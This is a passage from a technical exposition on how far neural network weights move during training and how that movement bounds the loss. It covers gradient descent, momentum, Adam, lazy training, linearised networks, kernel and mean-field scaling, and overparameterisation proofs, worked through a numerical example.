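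The total loss is no longer guaranteed to fall at each step, because a step that helps with one example can make the others worse. The derivation of the square-root bound therefore breaks down. Lei and colleagues recover the bound by induction. They assume that the weights have so far stayed within a multiple of √(ηT) of the start. The loss on each example is then nearly convex along the path, with its most negative curvature of order √(ηT/m). In the expansion of the squared distance, this curvature adds at most about η × √(ηT/m) × ηT per step, or (ηT)^(5/2)/√m over the whole run. If m is at least of order (ηT)³, the total is at most a multiple of ηT, which is small enough to preserve the square-root bound and complete the induction.

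This proof also needs a smooth activation and leaves ReLU as an open question. The paper by Zhou and colleagues on deep ReLU networks covers SGD, but the width then grows with the 26th power of the depth instead of the 22nd. Regularisation, which adds a penalty on the weights to the loss, can make the bound independent of the number of steps. *Resolution-Independent Analysis of Encoder-Decoder Operator Learning via Limiting Kernels* (Shi, Yang and Zhou, 2026) proves a displacement of order 1/λ for SGD with penalty strength λ, at widths of order λ⁻⁴ or more.

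### Momentum

With momentum, each update uses a running total of past gradients, v_t = βv_{t−1} + ∇L(W(t)), where β is a number below 1, often 0.9. A gradient therefore contributes to many later steps, with weights 1, β, β² and so on, which add up to at most 1/(1 − β). The telescoping bound becomes

D_T ≤ (η/(1 − β)) Σ s_t.

For β = 0.9 this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 10. If the loss never exceeds its starting value, the linear bound for the example rises from 0.1 to 1. Without that assumption, the exponential bound becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.7, so the assumption matters much more than it did without momentum. Some versions of the algorithm multiply each new gradient by 1 − β before adding it. The coefficients on the gradients then add up to at most 1, and the linear bound for plain gradient descent applies unchanged.

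### Adam

Adam, a very common optimiser for neural networks, also keeps a running average of the gradients, but rescales each weight's update separately. It divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients, plus a small damping constant ε that prevents division by zero.

On the first step, the running averages are just the gradient g and its square, so each weight moves by η|g|/(|g| + ε). In the running example a typical entry of the gradient is about 0.00002. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, practically every weight moves by the full η = 0.001, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. There are a million weights, so the first step has length

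η√(md) = 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

Plain gradient descent would have moved the matrix by about 0.00002. A gradient ten times smaller would make the gradient descent step ten times shorter but leave the Adam step almost unchanged.

This breaks the first inequality in the chain, since the length of a step no longer depends on s. It also brings back the dependence on width that dividing the output by √m had removed. If every weight keeps moving in the same direction for 100 steps, the matrix moves by 100, a tenth of its starting norm, and each neuron moves by 1. That is as large as a typical starting value of w_r·x, so we can no longer conclude that most neurons stay on or off as they began. Also, η is not a strict limit on how far a weight can move in one step. At the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two running averages, a large gradient after a long run of tiny ones moves a weight by about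 3η.

A smaller learning rate η and larger damping ε can restore the argument. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Gao, 2026) does this for two-layer tanh networks with both layers trained. Gao takes ε proportional to 1/√m, which is at least as large as the individual gradient entries, and η proportional to ε. Adam's denominator then varies by a factor of at most 2 between weights and over time, so Adam with full gradients behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of η/ε. Gradient norms again control the step lengths, and Gao bounds their sum over a run of any length. The permitted η/ε shrinks in proportion to 1 − β₁, where β₁ is the momentum parameter, and the theorem does not show any speed-up from momentum.

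For a width of 10,000, this choice makes ε at least of order 0.01, a million times the usual value. The proof therefore covers a version of Adam that does little rescaling. When ε is negligible, as it normally is, each step still moves the weights a distance that scales with η√(md), so keeping the total displacement fixed as the network gets wider requires a learning rate that falls like 1/√m.

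## Turning a short distance into a small change in loss

The residual size s = √(2L) changes by at most the distance the weights move, and the sums over steps limit that distance to D_T. So

|√(2L_T) − √(2L₀)| ≤ D_T.

In the running example, the exponential bound gives D_T ≤ 0.105 after 100 steps. The residual size started at 1, so it now lies between 0.895 and 1.105, which puts the loss between 0.400 and 0.611. This range is the same for any width m, as long as the network divides its output by √m.

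Width does matter for the stronger claim that the network stays close to its linearised version. Zhou and colleagues bound the mean squared gap between a deep ReLU network and its linearised version by m^(−1/3) times a polynomial in the depth and ηT. To bound the loss, we only need the weights to be near their starting values.

The inequality also covers inputs outside the training set, because the Lipschitz estimate holds for every unit-length input. The training data affect the bound only through how far the weights move. After 100 steps of the running example, the network's output is therefore at most 0.105 in absolute value on every unit-length input, so the test loss for ±1 labels also lies between 0.400 and 0.611.

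### Following the loss one step at a time

The lower end of that range is a little too pessimistic because it combines two assumptions that cannot both hold in the same run. The bound on D_T assumes that the residual size grows at every step, since larger errors mean longer steps, but the lower end of the range assumes that it shrinks.

It is better to follow s directly. Step t has length at most ηs_t, and s changes by at most the length of the step, so

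(1 − η)s_t ≤ s_{t+1} ≤ (1 + η)s_t.

Multiplying these inequalities over T steps and squaring gives, for η below 1,

(1 − η)^(2T) L₀ ≤ L_T ≤ (1 + η)^(2T) L₀.

This holds at every width, for any labels, any unit-length training inputs and any starting weights. In the example, the loss after 100 steps lies between 0.409 and 0.611. The lower end is slightly higher than before, and the upper end is the same because the exponential bound on the displacement already allowed for steady growth.

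The left-hand inequality also gives a minimum number of steps. To reach a loss of ε, gradient descent needs

T ≥ ln(L₀/ε) / (−2 ln(1 − η)),

which is close to ln(L₀/ε)/(2η) when η is small. Halving the loss in the running example takes at least 347 steps, and dividing it by 100 takes at least 2,302. The loss never reaches exactly zero, because each step leaves at least a fraction 1 − η of the residual size.

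The constant can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the dataset is a thousand copies of one example and every neuron starts switched on for it. Each step then multiplies the error by exactly 1 − η while all the neurons stay on. With normally distributed starting weights, only about half the neurons are on, so the factor is 1 − η/2 and halving the loss takes 693 steps. The same dataset shows why η has to be below 1, since gradient descent fits the data in a single step if every neuron is on and η = 1.

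For gradient flow, hold the total learning time t = ηT fixed and let the steps shrink. The factor (1 − t/T)^(2T) tends to e^(−2t), so

L_t ≥ L₀ e^(−2t).

At t = 0.1 this gives 0.4094, which agrees with the discrete bound to three decimal places. The two bounds differ noticeably when the steps are large. Two steps with η = 0.5 can reduce the loss to a sixteenth of its initial value, whereas gradient flow over the same total time of 1 cannot reduce it below 13.5%. The exponential form is therefore not a valid bound for gradient descent with a finite learning rate.

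### Using the actual inputs

A dataset of a thousand copies of one input is unusual. If we know the inputs, we can replace the constant 1 with a smaller one.

Put the training inputs into a matrix X with n rows and d columns, and let B be the operator norm of X divided by √n. If a neuron's weight vector changes by some vector u, its inner products with the n inputs change by the vector Xu, which has length at most B√n‖u‖. The argument for the Lipschitz estimate then goes through as before and gives |s(W) − s(V)| ≤ B‖W − V‖_F. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, since its norm is at most Bs. The step is shorter and each unit of distance matters less, so the learning rate η in the loss bound becomes ηB²:

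(1 − ηB²)^(2T) L₀ ≤ L_T ≤ (1 + ηB²)^(2T) L₀.

B equals 1 if all the inputs are the same. If the inputs point in many different directions, B is much smaller, although B² is never below 1/d. For 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, random matrix theory gives B² of about 0.0173, so halving the loss with η = 0.001 takes at least about 20,000 steps. The table shows the possible range of the loss for the same η and L₀ = 0.5.

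| Steps | ηT | Any unit-length inputs | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.409 to 0.611 | 0.498 to 0.502 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.068 to 3.69 | 0.483 to 0.518 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.00002 to about 11,000 | 0.420 to 0.595 |

If we know only that the inputs have length 1, the bound is useless by ηT = 5, since it allows almost any loss. It stays useful longer for random inputs, but by ηT = 100 it allows a range from 0.016 to 16. The bound is therefore useful only early in training, and B determines for how long.

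*A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network* (E, Ma and Wu, 2019) proves a two-sided version of the gradient bound when both layers are trained. The squared gradient norm lies between two multiples of the loss, which come from the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, the n by n matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs on different inputs. The upper multiple limits how quickly the loss can fall, like the bound derived here. The lower multiple forces the loss to fall, and the paper uses it to prove that a wide enough network fits any labels exponentially fast.

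The loss curve depends on the labels as well as the inputs. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) derived a nearly exact loss curve for very wide networks with small starting weights. They split the vector of labels into components along the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix. With the averaged loss used here, each step multiplies the error in the component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ/n, so the error shrinks fastest in components with large eigenvalues.

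For the running example with random inputs and coin-flip labels, their formula gives a halving time of roughly 1.2 million steps, while the data-dependent bound allows 20,000 steps and the general bound allows 347. On images from two classes of the MNIST digits and the CIFAR photographs, Arora and colleagues found that gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than random ones. The true labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, whereas random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Gradient descent was slowest on labels deliberately aligned with the eigenvector that has the smallest eigenvalue.

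### Why a wide network can still fit its data

In lazy training, wide networks reach zero loss while their weights barely move. This seems to conflict with these bounds, which imply that such a small movement can change the loss only slightly.

"Barely" refers to a different scale in each statement. The loss bound compares the displacement with the starting residual size, s₀ = 1. Descriptions of lazy training usually compare it with the norm of the starting weights, which is about 1,000 in the running example. A displacement of 1.4 is only 0.14% of the starting norm, but it is more than the distance of 1 that the bound requires for a perfect fit. The 100 steps of the running example can move the weights by at most 0.105, which is small on both scales, so the loss stays near 0.5.

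The starting norm does not appear in the bound, and it should not. Suppose the last entry of every input is zero. Setting the last weight of every neuron to a million would then change no output or gradient, so training would proceed exactly as before. The starting norm, however, would rise from 1,000 to 100 million, and any displacement would be a hundred thousand times smaller relative to it.

Little inside the network has to change to fit the dataset of a thousand identical examples. The output goes from 0 to the label when each of the 5,000 neurons that are on moves by 0.02. Half of them move down, and about 40 of those start close enough to zero to switch off. The loss falls to zero, while 99.6% of all the network's neurons stay on or off as they began.

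Chizat and colleagues turn this comparison into a general criterion for models that are smooth in their weights. For one small gradient step, they compare the relative change in the loss with the relative change in the model's derivative with respect to its weights. Training is lazy when the first is much larger. For the squared loss, the criterion is that

‖h − y‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖²

is much less than 1 at the start, where h is the vector of outputs, y the vector of labels, and Dh and D²h the first and second derivatives of h. A small value means that the model can remove its error before its derivative has changed much. The formula contains no norm of the weights. It also explains why proofs prefer a starting output near zero, because a large starting output would make ‖h − y‖ large. (The scale of the output matters too, as the choice between kernel scaling and mean-field scaling shows.)

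In experiments, relative movement shrinks with width mainly because the starting norm grows. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, found that as they widened the networks, the distance from initialisation stayed of constant order and could even decrease, while the norm of the trained weights grew. *Robustness in deep learning* reports a related pattern for two-layer networks.

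In that 2022 paper, a ratio that is small when training is lazy stayed almost constant from epoch to epoch and fell as the width increased. When the starting weights were chosen to avoid lazy training, the ratio was much higher and grew almost linearly over time.

### The shortest distance to a good fit

The inequality between distance and loss also works in the other direction. If the loss has fallen from L₀ to ε, the weights must have moved by at least

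D ≥ √(2L₀) − √(2ε).

Halving the loss in the running example takes a displacement of at least 0.29, and a perfect fit takes at least 1. The argument doesn't use gradient descent, so these minimums apply to any training method and to weights chosen by hand. They limit how quickly training can reduce the loss only if the steps are short. Adam's first step in the running example has length 1, so distance alone does not rule out a perfect fit after one step.

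Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, proved the same trade-off for any model trained on the squared loss. Let β be the most the output vector can change per unit change in the weights. Then the distance from the outputs to the labels, plus β times the distance of the weights from their starting point, is always at least the initial distance from the outputs to the labels. They also constructed a linear regression problem in which the two sides are equal at every step of gradient descent with a small learning rate, so the inequality cannot be improved in general.

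They also proved a matching upper limit, with β replaced by the smallest such factor, α. It applies to gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, provided that α is positive and the model's derivative varies little near the starting weights. Gradient descent then ends at most β/α times as far from the start as the nearest perfect fit.

For particular data, the minimum distance can be far above 1. Dividing by B, as in the data-dependent bound, raises it to about 7.6 for the random inputs of the running example. Coin-flip labels need still more movement. According to Arora and colleagues, the linearised network travels a distance of √(yᵀH⁻¹y) to fit the labels y, where H is the Gram matrix. Averaged over coin-flip labels, its square is the sum of the reciprocals of H's eigenvalues. The thousand eigenvalues average 1/2, so the sum is at least 2,000 and the root-mean-square distance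 is at least about 45.

That is only 4.5% of the starting norm, but if all the neurons move equally far, each moves by 0.45, which could switch a sizeable share of them on or off. At a width of 10,000, the linearised network therefore may not accurately describe how the real network fits a thousand random labels.

### The logistic loss

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y f(x) is positive when the output has the right sign. Its slope lies between −1 and 0. Let q be the average absolute value of the slope over the training examples. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) uses the same network as here and shows that the gradient's norm is at most q, which is itself at most 1 and at most the loss. Each step then has length at most η however large the loss is, so D_T ≤ ηT whether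 or not the loss goes down. At a symmetric start the loss is ln 2, about 0.693. Over the first 100 steps of the running example, no output can exceed 0.1 in size, so q stays at or below 0.525. This tightens the bound on the displacement to 0.053 and keeps the loss between 0.667 and 0.720.

Over long runs the logistic loss must fall much more slowly than the squared loss. The logistic loss is convex in z, so a step can lower the average loss by at most ηq², which is at most ηL². The reciprocal 1/L therefore grows by only about η per step, and reaching a loss of ε takes a total learning time of at least roughly 1/ε − 1/L₀. For ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, the minimum is about 98,000 steps, compared with 1,956 for the squared loss. The order 1/ε is correct up to logarithmic factors, because Ji and Telgarsky prove that gradient descent brings the average loss over the run down to ε in about that many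 steps if the gradients of the outputs at the start separate the two classes with a fixed margin.

No finite displacement brings the logistic loss to zero. An average loss of ε requires an average z of at least about ln(1/ε). From a symmetric start, no output can exceed the displacement, so reaching a loss of 0.01 takes a displacement of at least 4.6. Ji and Telgarsky's upper bound on the displacement also grows like ln(1/ε), multiplied by a factor that depends on the margin.

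### Accuracy can change while the loss does not

A network's classifications can change even when its loss stays near its starting value. With a symmetric initialization, every output is exactly zero at the start, so even a tiny movement of the weights can make the outputs positive or negative.

The first step of the running example illustrates this for random inputs and coin-flip labels. The new output on training input i is η/n times the sum of 0.5y_i, which comes from the example itself, and a contribution from the other 999 examples, which behaves like a random number with standard deviation 0.79. The output therefore has the right sign with probability about 74%, so training accuracy jumps to about 74%. But a typical output is only about one millionth in size, and the loss falls by 0.0000005. A learning rate a thousand times smaller would give the same accuracy after this step.

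In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved a more extreme result for the logistic loss. Their data form four clusters in high dimensions. Opposite clusters share a label, so no linear classifier can separate the classes, and a constant fraction of the training labels are wrong. After one step of gradient descent, the network predicts every training label, including the wrong ones, but its accuracy on new data is about 50%. The inputs are almost perpendicular, so each example's contribution to the network's output on that example outweighs those of all the others.

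Accuracy on new data then rises to nearly 100% within a number of steps that grows like n^0.01, while training accuracy stays perfect. Throughout these steps, the slope of the loss on each training example stays within 2/n^1.5 of its starting value of 1/2. Every output therefore has magnitude at most about 8/n^1.5, and the training loss is within about 4/n^1.5 of ln 2. A plot of the training loss would look almost flat during the transition from guessing to near-perfect classification of new data.

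The distance bound limits changes in accuracy when the outputs start away from zero, because an output can change sign only if it started within D_T of zero. With independent starting weights, the outputs in the running example have a typical size of 0.71, and the exponential bound on the displacement after 100 steps is about 0.13. So on average, at most about 14% of inputs can have changed class by then.

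## How width and output scaling enter the bound

The earlier bounds do not depend on the width m because the network divides its output by √m. With any other divisor, some dependence on m remains. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, studied the general form

f(x) = m^(−c) Σ a_r σ(w_r·x)

for c between 1/2 and 1, with a smooth activation σ, fixed signs a_r = ±1 and only the first layer trained. With σ = ReLU and c = 1/2, this is the network used so far. The choice c = 1/2 is called kernel scaling. The choice c = 1, mean-field scaling, makes the output an average over the neurons.

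### Redoing the estimates

Each neuron's gradient now has length at most s/m^c, so the gradient of the whole matrix has norm at most m^(1/2−c) s. The Lipschitz constant of the output in the weights changes by the same factor, since Cauchy–Schwarz still contributes √m and the factor in front is now m^(−c). A larger c makes each step shorter and also makes each unit of distance matter less. The factor therefore enters the loss bound squared, as the data constant B did:

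(1 − ηm^(1−2c))^(2T) L₀ ≤ L_T ≤ (1 + ηm^(1−2c))^(2T) L₀,

where the left-hand side needs ηm^(1−2c) to be below 1. The loss cannot change appreciably until the total learning time ηT is of order m^(2c−1). A perfect fit takes a displacement of at least m^(c−1/2), or m^(c−1) per neuron if all neurons move equally far. The table gives the values for the running example, with c = 0 standing for a network that does not divide its output at all.

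| | No scaling (c = 0) | Kernel scaling (c = 1/2) | Mean-field scaling (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the gradient norm at s = 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Order of ηT needed to change the loss | 1/m | 1 | m |
| Fewest steps that could halve the loss at η = 0.001 | 1 | 347 | about 3.5 million |
| Smallest displacement for a perfect fit | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| The same per neuron, if all move equally | 1/m = 0.0001 | 1/√m = 0.01 | 1 |

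The 3.5 million steps come from the same formula as the 347 steps, with η/m in place of η, so a network ten times wider would need ten times as many. On the dataset of a thousand identical examples, halving the loss takes 693 steps under kernel scaling and about 8 million under mean-field scaling.

Without any scaling, the learning rate of 0.001 is too large. On the identical examples, the first step multiplies the error by 1 − ηm/2 = −4 and the loss by 16. Training is stable only if η is of order 1/m. The starting output is also a problem unless the start is symmetric, because independent starting weights would give outputs of about 71 and a loss of about 2,500. Under mean-field scaling, they would give outputs of only about 0.007, so the symmetric start makes little difference.

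### Raising the learning rate to match

Researchers who study mean-field networks multiply the learning rate by m to avoid the long training time. Yang and Hu (2020) include this factor in their definition of mean-field scaling in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. In the running example, the factor raises η from 0.001 to 10. The loss bounds are then the same as for kernel scaling at η = 0.001, so the loss after 100 steps is between 0.409 and 0.611.

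However, each neuron can move up to 0.105 in those 100 steps, compared with 0.00105 under kernel scaling. For a given input, the average number of neurons that can have switched on or off rises from about 8 to about 840 out of 10,000. More generally, multiplying η by m^(2c−1) gives the same loss bounds for every c, but the limit on each neuron's movement is proportional to m^(c−1), so it shrinks with width when c is below 1 and does not depend on width when c = 1.

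Smooth activations allow the larger learning rate. The smoothness constant that Wang and colleagues derive shrinks like m^(1−2c), so their condition on η weakens as c grows. For a tanh version of the running example, the largest η this condition allows is about 0.28 at c = 1/2 and about 2,000 at c = 1.

Wang and colleagues also find that a larger c reduces the width needed to perform well on new data. Their main theorem needs m to be at least of order (ηT)³ at c = 1/2 but only (ηT)^(3/2) at c = 1. However, the same ηT reduces the loss much less at c = 1, which offsets part of this advantage. When m = 10,000, the condition m ≥ (ηT)^(3/2) limits ηT to about 464, and the loss can then fall by at most 9%. The theorem can still guarantee a small error because its corollary assumes that the best network has small weights. At c = 1, with tanh, that assumption limits the best network's outputs to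 m^(−1/6), or about 0.22 at this width.

### The linearised network

A large movement per neuron matters because it undermines the linear approximation on which convergence proofs rely. The linearised network is

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ⟨∇f₀(x), W − W(0)⟩,

where f₀(x) is the output at the starting weights and ∇f₀(x) is its gradient with respect to W. It is linear in the weights but usually not in the input. For a ReLU network it has a simple description: each neuron keeps the on-off state it had at the start for each input. A neuron that started on contributes w_r·x with its current weights, even if that number has become negative, and a neuron that started off contributes nothing.

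Gradient descent on any smooth model and gradient descent on its linearised version stay close for a while, and in lazy training they stay close until training stops.

For the ReLU network, we can estimate the gap between the two outputs directly. Only neurons that have switched contribute to it. If no neuron has moved further than R, each switched neuron contributes at most R before the scaling, and on average at most 0.8Rm neurons have switched. So the average gap is at most

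m^(−c) × 0.8Rm × R = 0.8 m^(1−c) R².

With the per-neuron movements in the table, this comes to 0.008 under kernel scaling and 0.8 under mean-field scaling. Both networks have to change their outputs by about 1, so the linearised network is a good approximation under kernel scaling but a poor one under mean-field scaling.

On the dataset of identical examples, only about 40 of the 10,000 neurons switch off under kernel scaling. Under mean-field scaling, each neuron whose value has to rise moves by about 3.2. Nearly all of the 2,500 neurons whose values have to fall, a quarter of the network, reach zero and switch off.

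Kernel scaling does not guarantee a small gap either. For random inputs with coin-flip labels, where each neuron has to move by about 0.45, the estimate is about 16, which is too large to be useful. Bringing it below 1 would take a width of about 2.6 million. Since the squared distance grows at least in proportion to the number of examples n, the required width grows at least as fast as n².

### Laziness comes from the scale of the output

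Chizat and colleagues show that wide networks are lazy because of the scale of their output, and that width matters only through its effect on that scale.

Scaling up the output can make a model lazy even if it has only one weight. Suppose h(w) = w + w²/2, and we train the output to equal 1, starting from w = 0. The weight has to move to 0.73, and the slope of h rises from 1 to 1.73, so the linear approximation is poor. If we multiply the output by 100, the weight only has to move to about 0.00995, and the slope of h changes by 1%, so the linear approximation is accurate.

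The general theorem covers any smooth model h whose output is zero at the start. Multiplying the output by α and dividing the loss by α² keeps the speed of training comparable across values of α. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move a distance of order 1/α. The distance between the true weights and those of the linearised model is only of order 1/α², and the two models' scaled outputs differ by order 1/α.

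For networks with one hidden layer, they write the factor in front of the sum as α(m) and bound the average of their laziness criterion by a constant times

m^(−1/2) + 1/(mα(m)).

The bound assumes a smooth activation and neurons whose average contribution at initialization is zero. Training becomes lazy as the width m grows if mα(m) goes to infinity. With α(m) = m^(−c), the last term is m^(c−1), the same rate as the per-neuron displacement in the table. Every c below 1 therefore leads to lazy training once the network is wide enough, but the required width can be very large. At c = 0.9, the term is about 0.4 at a width of 10,000 and reaches 0.1 only at a width of 10 billion. At c = 1, the term stays constant and the network approaches the mean-field limit, in which the neurons keep moving substantially.

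Since ReLU(kz) = k ReLU(z) for positive k, we can also express the scaling as a choice of starting weights by moving part of the factor m^(−c) inside the neurons. At a width of 10,000, mean-field scaling is the same as kernel scaling with starting weights 100 times smaller and a learning rate 10,000 times smaller. Fitting the data still takes a movement of around 0.01 per neuron, but w_r·x now also starts at around 0.01 instead of 1, so the movement is enough to switch many neurons on or off.

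### How long the approximation lasts

For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearised version after training time T by a multiple of T²/α. Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, improved this to T/α. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, the Gram matrix of a very wide network viewed as a function of two inputs.) Under kernel scaling, α is √m and training time corresponds to ηT, where T is now the number of steps. Ignoring constants, a network with 10,000 neurons stays close to its linearised version as long as ηT is well below 100, whereas the earlier bound guarantees this only when ηT is well below 10. At η = 0.001 these limits are 100,000 and 10,000 steps.

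The improvement depends on the displacement bounds. The gap grows at a rate proportional to the change in the Gram matrix, which is at most proportional to the displacement. Adding up over time, the linear bound on displacement gives a bound on the gap that grows as T², and the square-root bound gives T^(3/2). To get T, Boix-Adserà and Littwin compare the overall effect of training with the old and the new Gram matrix. In a simplified version of their proof, changing the derivative of the outputs by b changes the result of training for time T by at most about 2b√T, relative to the starting error. Since b is at most of order √T/α, this change is at most of order T/α.

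They also prove that no general bound can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. For any T and α, they construct a one-weight model, h(w) = aw + bw²/2, whose gap reaches the same order as the bound. A particular network may stay close to linear for longer. Their result assumes gradient flow and a twice-differentiable model, so it does not cover ReLU.

Over random starting weights, the output of an infinitely wide network under kernel scaling has a normal distribution at every point in training. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound how far the output of a finite network is from that distribution. The squared Wasserstein distance, which is the average squared shift needed to turn one distribution into the other, is at most of order (log m)/m. Ignoring constants, this is a typical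 shift of about 0.03 at a width of 10,000. The bound holds for training times that grow polynomially with m, and it assumes a bounded activation with a bounded and Lipschitz derivative.

### Shrinking the learning rate instead

Some papers report that the weights of a wide network move a distance of order m^(−1/2), while the bounds here give a distance of order 1. The difference comes from how the network is written. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives both versions.

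Their standard version has no factor in front. Instead, the weights in every layer after the first start with a variance of order 1/m. The gradient of the outputs then has norm up to K√m for some constant K, so they use a learning rate of η₀/m to keep training stable. Their proof shows that the error shrinks by a fixed factor per step, so step t has length at most

(η₀/m) × K√m × R₀(1 − η₀λ/3)^t.

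Here R₀ bounds the starting error, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix at infinite width. The steps form a geometric series and add up to at most 3KR₀/(λ√m).

The other version divides by √m inside the network and uses a learning rate η₀ that does not depend on the width m. The gradient norm is now at most K, and the same series adds up to at most 3KR₀/λ, regardless of width. Lee and colleagues point out that the two versions train identically if each layer has a suitable learning rate. The weights of the unscaled network therefore move a shorter distance without the network learning less, because its output is about √m times more sensitive to them, as in the no-scaling column of the table.

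The theorem requires an activation with a Lipschitz derivative, but their experiments include ReLU. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps, using the version with the square root inside. The relative change fell like 1/√m in the input and output weights and like 1/m in the weights between hidden layers. A displacement of constant size would produce these rates, since the starting norm of an input or output layer grows like √m and that of an m by m layer grows like m.

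They also compared networks directly with their linearised versions, and the gap shrank with width and grew with dataset size. A wide residual network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images still followed its linearised version closely. They concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may be close to linear, a more favourable view of lazy training than that of Chizat and colleagues.

### Scalings that never learn

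Yang and Hu classify all the set-ups of a fully connected network in which the factor in front of each weight matrix, the size of each layer's starting weights and the learning rate scale as powers of the width m. They then let m go to infinity while keeping the number of training steps fixed.

Some scalings are unstable, because the neurons' values or the outputs grow without limit as m increases. Others are trivial, meaning that the network's function never changes from its starting value, however many steps we choose in advance. Among the rest, either the values of the neurons in the last hidden layer change by an amount that doesn't vanish, which Yang and Hu call feature learning, or the network follows a fixed kernel, as its linearised version does. They prove that a scaling cannot do both if the activation is tanh or a smoothed ReLU. (A linear activation can do both.)

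For one hidden layer with standard normal weights and the factor m^(−c), their conditions agree with the loss bound. They train both layers, but the powers of m are the same. At a learning rate that does not depend on m, training is unstable for c < 1/2, follows a kernel at c = 1/2, and is trivial for c > 1/2. Mean-field scaling (c = 1) is therefore trivial unless the learning rate increases with m. A network of any fixed width can still learn, but one with 10,000 neurons needs at least 3.5 million steps to halve the loss. This minimum grows with the width, so a fixed number of steps reduces the loss less and less as the network gets wider.

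With the learning rate multiplied by m^(2c−1), the network follows a kernel for 1/2 ≤ c < 1 and learns features at c = 1. For c > 1, any learning rate large enough to change the function would make the neurons' values grow without limit as m increases, because each neuron would have to move by about m^(c−1).

Whether a network follows a kernel or learns features matters most for pretraining, in which the network learns one task and then adapts to another. In the kernel limit, the last hidden layer after pretraining is essentially the same as a random one, so a new output layer trained on top of it gains nothing from pretraining. Yang and Hu tested this on Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors. The vectors for US cities and states separated into groups in the feature-learning limit, but their positions were essentially random in the kernel limit.

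*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers such as Adam. It again excludes scalings that are unstable or leave training stuck at initialisation, and it also excludes those that reduce the optimiser's update rule or the activation to a trivial form. The remaining scalings split as before, except that the kernel regime becomes a nonlinear version called the operator regime, in which pretraining still has no benefit.

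## Bounds that hold however long training runs

The displacement bounds so far all grow with the total learning time ηT, at best like √(ηT). For the squared loss they are too loose in long runs, because a network that fits its data has zero gradient and its weights stop moving. Proving a bound that holds for every T requires showing that the step lengths shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

In the dataset of a thousand copies of one example, about half the neurons are on, so the gradient has norm 0.71s. Under gradient flow, s falls like e^(−t/2), where t is the total learning time. The distance travelled is √2(1 − e^(−t/2)), which is 0.07 at t = 0.1 and stays below √2 ≈ 1.41 however long training runs. If s fell only like 1/t, the distance bound would grow like the logarithm of t, without limit.

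### The circular argument

For a general dataset, collect the errors f(x_i) − y_i into a vector e. Under gradient flow,

de/dt = −(1/n) H(t) e,

where H(t) is the network's Gram matrix at time t. Its entry for inputs i and j is x_i·x_j times the fraction of neurons that are on for both inputs. If the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) never falls below some positive λ, the errors shrink geometrically:

s_t ≤ s₀ e^(−λt/n).

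The weight matrix moves at speed s_t at most, so integrating over all time gives D ≤ n s₀/λ.

H(t) depends on the weights, and we know that its smallest eigenvalue is bounded away from zero only while the weights are near their starting values. But we wanted to prove that the weights stay there. Staying close and fast decay of the error each imply the other, and we have not yet proved either.

The argument avoids circularity if the bounds leave some slack. Suppose that, as long as every neuron is within R of its start, the smallest eigenvalue is large enough for the decay to keep every neuron within some smaller distance R′. Then no neuron ever reaches distance R, because up to the first moment when one did, the decay would have kept every neuron within R′. The same reasoning kept both layers inside their ball.

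This reasoning requires the weights to move continuously. Gradient descent moves them in discrete steps, so the proof uses induction instead. If the loss has shrunk geometrically up to step k, the weights are still close to their initial values after that step, so the loss shrinks again on the next one.

### Counting the neurons that can switch

Du and colleagues give the details of the argument for the network studied here. Golikov (2020) works through the same proof with explicit constants in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*.

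The proof starts from the Gram matrix of an infinitely wide network, H^∞, whose entries are

H^∞_ij = x_i·x_j (π − arccos(x_i·x_j)) / (2π).

Its smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. It is about 0.14 for the random inputs of the running example. If two inputs are an angle θ apart, λ₀ is at most about θ/(2π). A small value is expected when θ is small, because nearly identical inputs with opposite labels are hard to fit.

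At a finite width, the starting Gram matrix H(0) is an average over m random neurons, so it differs a little from H^∞. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its mean, bounds this difference in each entry. Summing over the n² entries shows that the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least 3λ₀/4 with probability 1 − δ, provided that m ≥ 128 n² ln(n/δ)/λ₀². For the running example with δ = 0.01, this already requires about 75 billion neurons.

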